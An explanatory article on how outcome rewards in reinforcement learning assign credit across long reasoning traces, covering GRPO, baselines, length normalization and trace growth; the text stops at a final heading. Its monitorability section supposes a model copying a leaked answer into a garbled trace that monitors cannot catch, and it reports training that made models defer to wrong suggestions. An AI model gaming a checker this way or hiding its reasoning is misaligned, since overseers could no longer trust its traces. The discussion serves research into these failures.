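# Credit assignment in long reasoning traces: how training rewards shape chain of thought

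## Reasoning traces, rewards and the problem of assigning credit

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. For a mathematics question, the trace contains calculations, revisions and checks, often running to thousands of words, while the final answer is short. Developers train models to write useful traces mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a procedure scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Usually the score depends only on the final answer, so the algorithm must use one number to adjust thousands of small choices. How it calculates those adjustments affects how long traces grow, how sound their steps are and how far a reader can rely on them.

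### Writing as a sequence of decisions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. This drawing is sampling, and because of it the same question put twice to the same model yields two different traces. The rule that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token is the policy. In practice the policy is simply the model with its current parameters. The probability of a whole trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

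$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything the model wrote before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens.

In reinforcement learning, the standard way to describe such a process is as a Markov decision process, which *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines for text. The state is the question plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state, which is the old text with that token added to the end. The reward is zero at every step until the model produces a special token that ends the text, at which point the model receives a score. In the version that *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) uses, generation can also stop because the trace reaches a length limit.

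In robotics or games, designers commonly discount a reward that lies many steps away, so that it counts for less. Language-model training almost never does this. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the score belongs to the text as a whole, so there is no principled reason to shrink the early tokens' share. Without discounting, the reward still to come is the final score $R$ at every token, so the reward signal alone does not distinguish one position from another.

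An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final answer or result. A process reward scores an individual step of the trace, so it needs a judge of steps, either a person or a process reward model trained for the job. Outcome rewards are far easier to produce when a program can check the answer, by comparing a number with the answer key or running code against tests. Lambert calls this kind of training by its common name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It was a small final stage, on about 10,000 questions, in training the openly documented Tülu 3 models. The Chinese company DeepSeek then made it central to training its reasoning model R1. The great advantage of an automatic checker over a learned judge is that the model cannot raise its score with an answer that only looks right. However, the checker gives a lucky guess the same reward as a correct derivation.

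### Four traces for one question

For example, suppose a model is asked how many positive whole numbers divide 360. The usual method is to factorize 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5, add one to each exponent, and multiply the results, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. The model samples four traces, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 if its answer is 24 and 0 otherwise.

| Trace | Answer | Reward | Tokens | Course of the trace |
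|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 1 | 100 | Uses the method above without a slip |
| B | 24 | 1 | 400 | Uses the same method, but spends tokens 101 to 300 adding up the divisors, a useless detour |
| C | 18 | 0 | 100 | Factorizes wrongly at the outset, as 2² × 3² × 5 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 400 | Factorizes correctly and checks the result over 200 tokens, then at token 201 starts to multiply the exponents as they stand, 3 × 2 × 1, and never recovers |

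A teacher marking these traces by hand would strike out the middle of B, praise the first half of D and circle one mistake in D. The rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 contain none of this information. Credit assignment is the task of deciding how much each part of a trace contributed to the reward, and so how strongly training should reinforce it.

"Contributed" can be defined fairly exactly. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, treats credit as a difference between two expected rewards. To estimate a token's credit, one keeps the preceding text the same, lets the model continue many times from the token it actually wrote and many times from a substitute, and compares the average scores. At token 201 of D the difference would be large, since a start on the right rule would very probably have led to 24. Inside B's detour it would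 be close to zero. The difference depends on the substitute and on the policy that writes the continuations, so a token has no single "true" credit until someone has fixed both. Estimating credit also takes a lot of computation, because every position needs its own continuations.

Real traces are much longer than these four. Zhang estimates about 500 tokens for school-level word problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics, where DeepSeek-R1 averaged around 23,000 on one well-known contest. Lambert says that training systems for reasoning models have to handle 10,000 to over 100,000 tokens per answer. The reward is a single bit, right or wrong, regardless of the trace's length.

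*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this with ordinary supervised training, in which the model learns to predict a given text and every token supplies a correction. The information per example grows with the number of tokens in supervised training but stays constant with a reward at the end, so for traces of thousands of tokens the model absorbs roughly a thousand times less per token. The article counts 5.3 million sampled traces in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, R1's forerunner, which gives at most 5.3 million bits for the entire run, well under a megabyte. When a model already solves a question 95 times in 100, the result of one more attempt carries only about 0.3 bits.

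Thinking Machines also has experimental evidence that fits the estimate. The company trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems by adjusting only about 3 million added parameters, and the result matched that of training all the parameters. The experiment does not measure how much information the rewards carried, but we would expect this result if they carried little. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle of how reinforcement learning can work at all if rewards carry so little information. It mentions the argument some draw from this, that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviour already present in the model.

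The credit assignment problem is much older than language models. A program that learns chess only from wins and losses faces it too, because a game contains dozens of moves and the program can't tell from the result which one lost it. The obvious first approach is to give every decision equal credit, which works tolerably well when the decisions are largely independent of one another. The steps of a proof depend on one another, but Zhang reports that this crude method still works for shorter traces.

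### Three choices under one name

Papers on this subject often contrast "token-level" with "sequence-level" methods, where a sequence is the whole trace. These terms refer to at least three separate design choices, and a reader who confuses them will see contradictions in the literature that don't exist.

All three appear in the quantity that training tries to increase. Leaving aside some safeguards, it has this form:

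$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t} c_i \; w_{i,t} \; A_{i,t}$$

The sums run over every token $t$ of every trace $i$. $A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better a trace or token did than expected. A positive advantage raises the token's probability, a negative one lowers it, and the magnitude sets the strength of the update. $w$ is the importance ratio, the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. $c$ is the weight a token receives when the algorithm averages over the batch.

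| Choice | "Token-level" | "Sequence-level" |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage $A$ | Tokens of one trace can have different values | One value for the whole trace |
| Averaging, $c$ | Every token in the batch counts equally | Every trace counts equally |
| Importance ratio $w$ | One ratio for each token | One ratio for the whole trace |

Strictly speaking, only the choice of advantage is credit assignment. Training can raise the probability of the first half of D and lower that of the rest if advantages may differ within a trace. With one advantage per trace, all 400 tokens of D are pushed in the same direction, whether good or bad. Lambert connects this with two ways of framing the problem, in which either each token is an action or the whole response is a single action with a single score. *SeeUPO* (2026) calls these framings "token-level" and "sequence-level". Group Relative Policy Optimization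 (GRPO), a widely used method that compares several traces for the same question, gives every token of a trace the same advantage.

The averaging method determines how strongly training pushes on a token in a short trace compared with one in a long trace. The four traces contain 1,000 tokens in all. If every token counts equally, each has a weight of 1/1,000. If the algorithm instead averages within each trace and then across the four, a token in A has a weight of 1/400 and a token in B only 1/1,600. Dividing a trace's contribution by its number of tokens in this way is called length normalization. It does not distinguish B's detour from B's useful steps, since all tokens in B have the same weight. Lambert lists another option, dividing every trace's contribution by the same fixed maximum length, which also gives all tokens equal weight.

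The importance ratio corrects for changes in the policy between sampling and updating. Sampling is slow, so training systems often take several update steps on one batch of traces, and by the later steps the policy differs slightly from the one that generated them. Because the probability of a trace is a product over its tokens, the exact ratio for B is a product of 400 token ratios, which can become very large or very small. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) groups the common methods by how they handle this. GRPO and the older Proximal Policy Optimization use a separate ratio for each token. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) uses one ratio per trace and normalizes it for length to limit extreme values, on the ground that a correction per token is a poor match for a reward per trace.

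These choices can be combined freely. *ARLArena* (2026) gives a general objective for training agents that uses one advantage per trace and one ratio per token, and allows several averaging schemes. GSPO is "sequence-level" in its ratios, but it assigns credit the same way GRPO does, so both methods give D's sound opening and its fatal error the same advantage.

### What a correct answer leaves open

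Apart from getting the answer, people read traces mainly to find out what a model is doing and why. Three properties of a trace matter for this.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace states the considerations that produced the answer. It is hard to test because it concerns the relation between the text and the computation inside the model. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, call a step faithful only if the model's internal activity encodes the step's content and that encoding helps cause the output. Legibility is the degree to which a person can read and follow the trace. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, grade it from 0 to 4 separately from correctness, so a confused argument in plain English can still score well. Monitorability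 is the degree to which a reader of the trace, human or machine, can predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adopts Guan and colleagues' definition, "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions", along with the point that one has to name the property. The property could be why the model gave an answer, what steps it took, or whether the output has some flaw.

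A trace can have some of these properties without the others. Li and colleagues had a model analyse computer code for security holes, then asked a jury of three other models to grade the analyses, given the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer. The jury picked the right grade 42% of the time, while always giving the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time. Yet when the researchers suppressed an internal signal linked to the step of identifying a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. The statistical support for that difference is borderline, and the result falls well short of showing that the traces were faithful. But it shows why a monitor's failure is weak evidence that a trace is unfaithful.

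A correct answer guarantees none of the three. In the example of the divisors of 360, the prompt might happen to contain a stray line from the answer key, "24". The model writes some garbled arithmetic, half of it in a language the questioner does not know, then copies the number as its answer without ever mentioning the line. The checker returns 1, as it did for trace A. But the trace omits what produced the answer, the questioner cannot follow it, and a monitor looking for copied answers would find no evidence of copying in it.

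Milder lapses of this kind occur in practice. Emmons and colleagues looked only at hard problems that five reasoning models from 2025 had solved correctly. They had one of the five, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade the traces for legibility and for coverage, which is whether a trace contains all the reasoning the answer required. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes switched to Chinese whatever the user's language, and some of its traces lacked most of the necessary calculations. In some traces from GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, the final solution was "never mentioned or supported by the reasoning". These lapses were exceptions, and average scores ran from 97% to nearly 100% for legibility and from 95% to 99% for coverage. Since Gemini 2.5 Pro might have graded its own traces too generously, the researchers repeated the grading with Gemini 2.5 Flash, also one of the five, and got similar results.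 However, the problems were hard enough that the models probably had to reason in writing to solve them, and no model in the test had an incentive to hide anything.

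## How one reward for the answer reaches every token

The checker in the divisors example reads only the number at the end of each trace. Training still changes the probability of every token in the trace. It uses the policy gradient, a formula that converts a score for a whole text into an adjustment of the model's parameters.

### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the average score over all the texts the model might write for a question $x$, each weighted by its probability:

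$$J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

Here $y$ is a complete text, trace and answer together, and $R(y)$ is its reward. The gradient $\nabla J$ lists how fast $J$ changes as each parameter changes, so a small step along it raises the expected reward. The checker gives a particular text the same reward whatever the parameters are. Only the text's probability depends on them, and since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$,

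$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[ R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over texts that the model produces. A training system can't list every possible text, but it can estimate the average by sampling a few. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

The probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. If the trace takes up the first $K$ of $T$ tokens and the answer takes up the rest, then

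$$R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{K} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \; + \; R(y)\sum_{t=K+1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The same reward multiplies both sums. If the answer in trace A is a single token, 99 of the 100 terms belong to text the checker never reads. Those terms belong in the exact calculation because the trace affects how likely the right answer is. The model can therefore raise its score by writing better traces as well as by answering better at the end of them. If training used only the answer terms, it would teach the model to write "24" after any working, including the working in trace C.

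Each term in the sum affects the choice of one token. Before choosing a token, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities. A positive reward raises the chosen token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) writes out this rule for a small simulated policy. The chosen token's score rises by 0.9 units if its probability was 0.1, but by only 0.01 if its probability was 0.99. Grammar and arithmetic largely determine many of the tokens in a trace, so most of the update falls on tokens where the model was unsure.

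### Baselines and group comparisons

With raw rewards of 1 and 0, training would raise the probability of every token in A and B, while C and D would produce no update. On a question the model nearly always gets right, training would raise the probability of almost everything the model writes. To avoid this, training systems subtract a baseline $b$, an estimate of the expected reward on the question, and multiply the gradient by $R - b$ instead of $R$.

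Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so

$$\sum_v \pi(v)\,\nabla \log \pi(v) = \nabla \sum_v \pi(v) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

and a constant multiplied by this average is still zero. The baseline does reduce the variation from one sample to the next. The only condition is that $b$ must not depend on the text it is subtracted from.

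The leave-one-out baseline meets this condition because it is the mean reward of the other traces sampled for the same question. For A, the other three rewards are 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1/3, so A's advantage is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. For C, the other rewards are 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 2/3, so C's advantage is 0 − 2/3 = −2/3.

GRPO uses the mean of the whole group, including the trace itself, and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

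$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

For the four traces, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Trace | Reward | Leave-one-out advantage | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.67 | +0.5 | +1 |
| B | 1 | +0.67 | +0.5 | +1 |
| C | 0 | −0.67 | −0.5 | −1 |
| D | 0 | −0.67 | −0.5 | −1 |

The group mean strictly violates the condition on baselines, because it includes the trace's own reward. This only multiplies the average update by $(G-1)/G$, here 3/4, without changing its direction, so a larger step size compensates for it.

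Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it changes how much each question counts. If a fraction $p$ of the traces in a group are correct, each correct trace gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. In a group of 16 with a single success, the successful trace gets +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If we measure a question's weight by the sum of its absolute advantages, this question has about 48% of the weight of one that the model solves half the time, compared with 23% without the division. Rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones therefore have more influence under GRPO. If all the traces in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

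GRPO is attractive in practice because it doesn't require a second network to estimate expected rewards (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025, *RL in Name Only?*). Such a network can be as large as the model being trained.

### Why equal credit works on average

A method that penalizes all of D for one mistake can still teach a model to factorize correctly, because other traces begin the same way.

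Take some point in a trace, and let $h$ be the text up to there. The prefix value $V(h)$ is the expected reward if the model continues from that point. Let $V(hv)$ be the prefix value once the model has added the token $v$. Averaged over many samples, the policy gradient moves the raw score of $v$ by

$$\pi(v \mid h)\,\big[\,V(hv) - V(h)\,\big]$$

The bracket is the token's credit in the sense Zhang gives the word, with the model's own usual choices as the substitute. So although the algorithm gives the same number to every token of a trace, the average over traces gives each token what it deserves. If the model is just as likely to succeed after $v$ as after the alternatives, the bracket is zero and so is the average push. (This assumes that the averaging scheme does not weight traces by length, which many do.)

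The same reasoning applies to the opening of D. If the four traces are representative and the factorization is treated as a single choice, the model factorizes correctly three times in four, and two of those three traces reach 24. The prefix value is then 1/2 before the factorization, 2/3 after a correct one and 0 after C's wrong one. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the average push is 3/4 × (2/3 − 1/2) = +0.125 on the correct factorization and 1/4 × (0 − 1/2) = −0.125 on the wrong one. D's penalty falls on a correct factorization, but the rewards of A and B outweigh it.

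D's 200 tokens of checking fare worse, because no other trace in the group contains a check. Suppose checking raises the chance of success from 2/3 to 4/5. Training would then favour it over thousands of traces, but one check in five would still come before a failure. D is such a case, so this update makes checking less likely.

B's detour is the opposite case. Adding up the divisors didn't help produce the answer, so over many samples the detour should appear at the same rate in correct and incorrect traces. In this group it appears once, in a correct trace, so all 200 of its tokens get an advantage of +1. Training reinforces them as strongly as the multiplication that produced the answer.

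To see how often such an accident happens, suppose the model is equally likely to write "so" or "thus" in each of the four traces, and the choice has no effect on the result. "Thus" gets no net push only if it occurs equally often in the two correct traces and the two wrong ones, which has a probability of 3/8. In the other 5/8 of cases, the update favours one word by chance. Larger groups help slowly, since halving the typical imbalance relative to group size takes four times as many traces.

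These accidental pushes have no preferred direction, so over a long run many of them cancel, though not necessarily all. Nothing in the reward returns a neutral habit to its original frequency, so that frequency can drift, much as a neutral gene's does in a small population. Some training objectives counteract this drift by penalizing movement away from the original model.

### How noise grows with length

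The update from one trace is a sum of one term per token, all multiplied by the same advantage. For tokens that don't affect the result, each term is random noise with an average of zero. These terms partly cancel, so the size of their sum grows with the square root of their number. A 400-token trace therefore has twice as much of this noise as a 100-token trace, if their tokens are about equally uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 23,000 tokens on hard competition problems, which would give about 15 times the noise of a 100-token trace. If the useful part of the update stayed the same size, training would need roughly 230 times as many traces to average the noise down to the same level.

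The useful part may also shrink for any given token. When success depends on 50 decisions instead of two, each one usually changes the prefix value less, but the advantage applied to it is just as large and unpredictable.

Both estimates are rough, because a long trace may contain many tokens that the model was almost certain to write, and these add little noise. But they are broadly consistent with Zhang's judgment that equal credit becomes less informative as the attempt gets longer. Zhang is mainly concerned with agents, models that work through many rounds of tool use. Their attempts routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, and in one software-engineering setup they averaged about 64 turns. If such an agent makes a wrong tool call at the third turn, every correct action afterwards receives the same penalty as the mistake.

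### The demonstration by DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 DeepSeek showed that the crude method could train a strong reasoning model, R1-Zero. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, and applied GRPO without first training the model on worked examples of reasoning.

The reward had two parts, both set by simple rules. The accuracy reward depended on whether an automatic checker accepted the final answer. The format reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer in the required place. Neither part measured the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this stage because it expected the policy to exploit them.

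DeepSeek highlighted R1-Zero's results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely works. According to DeepSeek's first report, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and its traces grew much longer. When DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per problem and took the most common one, accuracy reached 86.7%.

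Later models score far higher, but the run showed that one reward per trace can improve reasoning across thousands of tokens. Zhang attributes the first wave of credit-assignment methods for language models to this success. The run included no comparison with finer-grained credit, so we cannot tell how many of the 5.3 million sampled traces went into averaging out noise. We also cannot tell from the accuracy figures whether the individual steps became sounder.

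### Is this only fine-tuning on filtered samples?

Samineni and colleagues argue that this kind of training is barely reinforcement learning, because of two assumptions in the standard setup. The first is that a state is the text so far, which makes it only a record of the model's own actions. The second is that the final reward spreads evenly over all the tokens. In their view, these assumptions together reduce a sequence of decisions to a contextual bandit, a much simpler problem in which the learner sees a situation (the question), makes one choice (the entire response) and receives one reward.

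They then simplify the GRPO objective step by step. They drop the penalty for moving away from the original model, and assume that the importance ratios stay within the range where clipping has no effect. Because all the tokens of a trace share an advantage, it moves outside the sum over tokens. The traces for a question then fall into two sets, one with a common positive advantage and one with a common negative advantage:

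$$\frac{1}{G}\left[\;\sum_{i \in \text{correct}} \frac{A^{+}}{T_i}\sum_{t} w_{i,t} \;+ \sum_{i \in \text{wrong}} \frac{A^{-}}{T_i}\sum_{t} w_{i,t}\right]$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in trace $i$ and $w_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio. The first half closely resembles older methods such as Self-Taught Reasoner (2022), in which a developer lets the model attempt many questions, trains it to imitate the attempts with correct answers, and repeats. The second half lowers the probability of the wrong attempts. Samineni and colleagues call the combination filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. They report that it performs about as well as GRPO across several families of models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic.

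The paper concludes that the method's value lies in sampling from the current model and filtering by outcome. It also suggests that the method may refine abilities the model already has rather than teach it new ones.

The algebra is right, but the resemblance to supervised training comes from the policy gradient in general and doesn't depend on the two assumptions about language. At the first update after sampling, every importance ratio equals 1 and its gradient is the gradient of the token's log-probability, so GRPO raises the likelihood of some of the model's own texts and lowers that of others. REINFORCE does the same with actions on any problem. For example, a program that learns chess this way raises the probability of the moves it made in games it won.

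The second assumption is also a smaller departure than it sounds. Samineni and colleagues object that equal credit ignores the "return-to-go", the reward still to come from each intermediate point. Without discounting, however, the return-to-go is the final score at every token, and classical REINFORCE would use it too. GRPO leaves out a separate baseline for each prefix, which would account for D doing well until token 201. As the derivation above shows, the average update already reflects the value of each decision, but a baseline at each prefix could make the update less noisy.

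The bandit description fits GRPO better than it fits the problem. In a true bandit, nothing comes between the choice and the payoff. D has 400 intermediate points, and a researcher can estimate the prefix value at any of them by sampling continuations, though GRPO doesn't do this.

GRPO still differs from ordinary filtering. A model trained only to imitate correct traces learns most from the questions it already solves. If it solves a question 15 times in 16, imitation adds 15 correct traces to the training data, while GRPO gives each of those traces a weight of +0.26 and the one failure a weight of −3.87. Samineni and colleagues got comparable results with simpler weights, which suggests that the exact weighting matters little on their two benchmarks. However, GSM8K traces are only about 500 tokens long by Zhang's estimate, so the result is weak evidence about traces fifty times that length.

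The equivalence with fine-tuning shows less about whether training can produce new abilities than the paper suggests. A single update can only reweight texts that the model could already produce. But each round samples from the updated model, so a text that was extremely improbable at the start can become likely enough to sample after many rounds. Whether this happens in practice has to be tested.

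### Which text becomes more common

If training reinforces whole traces according to the result, it in effect rewards any text that correlates with passing the checker. Sound reasoning correlates with passing, often very strongly, but a habit of phrasing, a lucky guess, or a number copied from a leaked answer key may too.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for studying why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures are responsible. The work was led by Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework quantifies these pressures. The group argues that discussion of the subject has relied mostly on qualitative arguments, which are hard to compare or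 test against one another. They tested the framework across several training pipelines and a range of models. The aim is to find the pressure that makes an undesirable trait spread, so that developers can remove it.

Separating the pressures matters because detours like B's could become more common over a training run for several reasons. They might help the model reach the right answer in some way nobody has noticed, they might spread by accident, as in the group of four, or they might tend to occur in traces that succeed for another reason.

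The last possibility is consistent with the result that useless tokens get no push on average. Suppose the model starts some traces with a careful factor tree and others with a guess. The factor trees succeed much more often, and the model tends to add a cheerful remark after drawing one. The remark has no effect on the answer, so the average push on it, given the trace so far, is zero. But training makes factor trees more common, so the remarks become more common too.

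Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking, and give a formula for the total change in a trait. Let $s(y)$ be the amount of the trait in a text, for instance 1 if the text contains a detour and 0 if not. Let $\omega(y)$ be the text's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait then changes by the covariance of the two:

$$\Delta\, \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

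The second equality holds because $\omega$ averages to 1. In evolutionary biology, this relation is part of the Price equation, which describes how selection changes a trait's average from one generation to the next. Suppose A to D are the only traces the model can write, each with probability 0.25, and an update moves A and B to 0.30 and C and D to 0.20. Traces with a detour rise from 25% to 30% of the total, those with a check fall from 25% to 20%, and those with a correct factorization rise from 75% to 80%.

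To isolate hitchhiking, the researchers simulated a policy with 512 questions and 16 possible responses to each. Every response had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and some responses also had a trait that did not affect the reward. GRPO made the trait more common when it was more frequent among high-quality responses, and rarer when it was more frequent among poor ones.

Soubki and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 20 updates and followed 15 features of its internal activity. At the start, five of these correlated most positively with reward, five most negatively and five hardly at all. The first set generally grew stronger and the second weaker, levelling off after three to five updates, while the third stayed near its starting level overall. The changes the formula gave for each update had a 0.98 correlation with the measured changes.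 Because the formula is true by algebra, this result mainly confirms that a limited sample can estimate it well. The formula also requires the probabilities after the update, so it accounts for a change that has already happened, and they say it can't forecast a training run.

Their most informative experiment involves a trait that itself earns reward. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with prompts in which a user passed on an answer someone had suggested. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In different runs, the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. After 100 updates, the models trained with suggestions that were right at least 50% of the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a test. The models from the 10% and 25% runs were hardly influenced, like models that had seen no suggestions.

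With four options, copying a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time is no better than guessing. If the suggestion is right half the time, copying it doubles the score of a model that can't do the arithmetic. So training reinforced deference here mainly because it raised the score, not because it happened to accompany something else that did, and a model with better arithmetic might have relied on it less. These models answered with a single letter and wrote no trace, but if they had written one, the update would have reinforced whatever working came before the copied answer, whether or not it mentioned the suggestion.

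## Length normalization and the growth of traces

R1-Zero's traces grew steadily longer as DeepSeek trained it. Many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work and correct it. A more mundane explanation is that GRPO divides each trace's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in the trace, which penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. The argument that every token receives the right credit on average assumes no such division.

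### Three ways to average

Let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the importance ratio of token $t$ in trace $i$ times its advantage. For a group of $G$ traces, the original GRPO formula averages within each trace and then over the traces:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}$$

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, average over all the tokens of the group at once:

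$$\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}$$

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, divide by a constant $L$, such as the largest number of tokens the model may generate. They call their method Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right":

$$\frac{1}{G\,L}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}$$

With advantages of +1 and −1 and a limit of 500 tokens, each token in the divisors example gets the following weight.

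| Trace | Answer | Tokens | Per trace (GRPO) | All tokens (DAPO) | Constant divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 100 | +0.0025 | +0.001 | +0.0005 |
| B | right | 400 | +0.000625 | +0.001 | +0.0005 |
| C | wrong | 100 | −0.0025 | −0.001 | −0.0005 |
| D | wrong | 400 | −0.000625 | −0.001 | −0.0005 |

The relative weighting of the traces matters, but the overall scale matters little because a larger learning rate can make up for it. Under GRPO, a token in A gets four times the reinforcement of a token in B, so training favours short traces among the correct ones. A token in C gets four times the penalty of a token in D, so training discourages long wrong traces less than short ones.

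Within one group, the all-token average and the constant divisor differ only in scale, but that difference can change over a training run. If traces double in length, the all-token average halves the weight of every token, while the constant divisor keeps it the same. DAPO's formula also averages within each question's group, so a token counts for less on a question with long traces than on one with short traces.

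GRPO's division by trace length spreads the penalty on a long wrong answer more thinly. It gives every trace the same total push, 0.25, so each token in a long trace receives less. With the all-token average, D receives a total push of 0.4 and C only 0.1. D therefore has more effect on the update as a whole, but this is because it contains more tokens, each of which gets the same penalty as a token in C. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gets this backwards when it attributes the thinner penalty to the all-token average and recommends averaging per trace to fix it.

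### What the division rewards

The policy gradient raises the average of whatever number multiplies $\nabla \log \pi(y)$. In GRPO, ignoring clipping and treating the group's mean and standard deviation as fixed, that number is the advantage divided by the length of the trace. Training therefore raises the advantage per token instead of the reward. This score is +0.01 for A, +0.0025 for B, −0.0025 for D and −0.01 for C. Changing a trace like C into one like D raises the score, although both are wrong.

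This does not mean GRPO makes all traces longer. Suppose the model's first token determines whether it writes 100 tokens or 400, and each length leads to the right answer half the time, as in the group of four. A's push towards a short trace and C's push away from it cancel, as do the pushes from B and D, so the model becomes no more likely to choose the longer trace.

The bias appears once the text so far has largely determined the outcome. Suppose that after C's wrong factorization the model either finishes at token 100 or rambles to token 400, with equal probability, and fails in both cases. The penalty per token is 0.0025 for finishing and 0.000625 for rambling, with a mean of about 0.0016. On average, this gives rambling a push of about +0.0005 and finishing about −0.0005. If every token had the same weight, both pushes would be zero. After a correct factorization the signs reverse,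 and the model learns to finish quickly.

So dividing by length should lengthen wrong traces and shorten correct ones. Whether the average length rises or falls depends on the mix of the two. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), a report on a model that lists the objects in crowded images, describes a case where the division favoured shorter outputs. Early in training, short lists were more likely to earn a positive advantage, and the division strengthened the push towards them, and so towards listing fewer objects. The report gives this as its reason for using a constant divisor.

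*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that removing the division by length, as Dr. GRPO does, reduces bias but makes the gradient more variable. Noise grows only with the square root of a trace's length, so dividing by length makes long traces less noisy than short ones. GRPO's averaging keeps a few very long traces from dominating an update.

### Testing Dr. GRPO

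To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In both runs, traces grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, the traces kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model was about as accurate as the GRPO model, and its wrong answers were substantially shorter. Trace length differed in the same way for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that had received extra pretraining on mathematics.

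The result fits the prediction about wrong traces, but Dr. GRPO removes the division by the group's standard deviation as well as the length normalization. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives some questions more weight than others, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. They note that reinforcement learning systems commonly normalize advantages over a whole batch, which does not change the weight of questions relative to each other. Hard questions tend to have longer traces, so changing their weight could by itself change trace length.

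Liu and colleagues inspected five open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), including those in the widely used libraries trl, OpenRLHF and verl, and found that all five divided the loss by the length of the response, although PPO's formula does not. The growth in traces that several teams had seen with PPO therefore does not rule out the division by length in GRPO's formula as a cause. The team suspects that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where software packs text into blocks of fixed size, so taking the mean over a block divides by a constant. In reinforcement learning, the same code divides by a number that differs from trace to trace.

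### Why R1-Zero's traces grew

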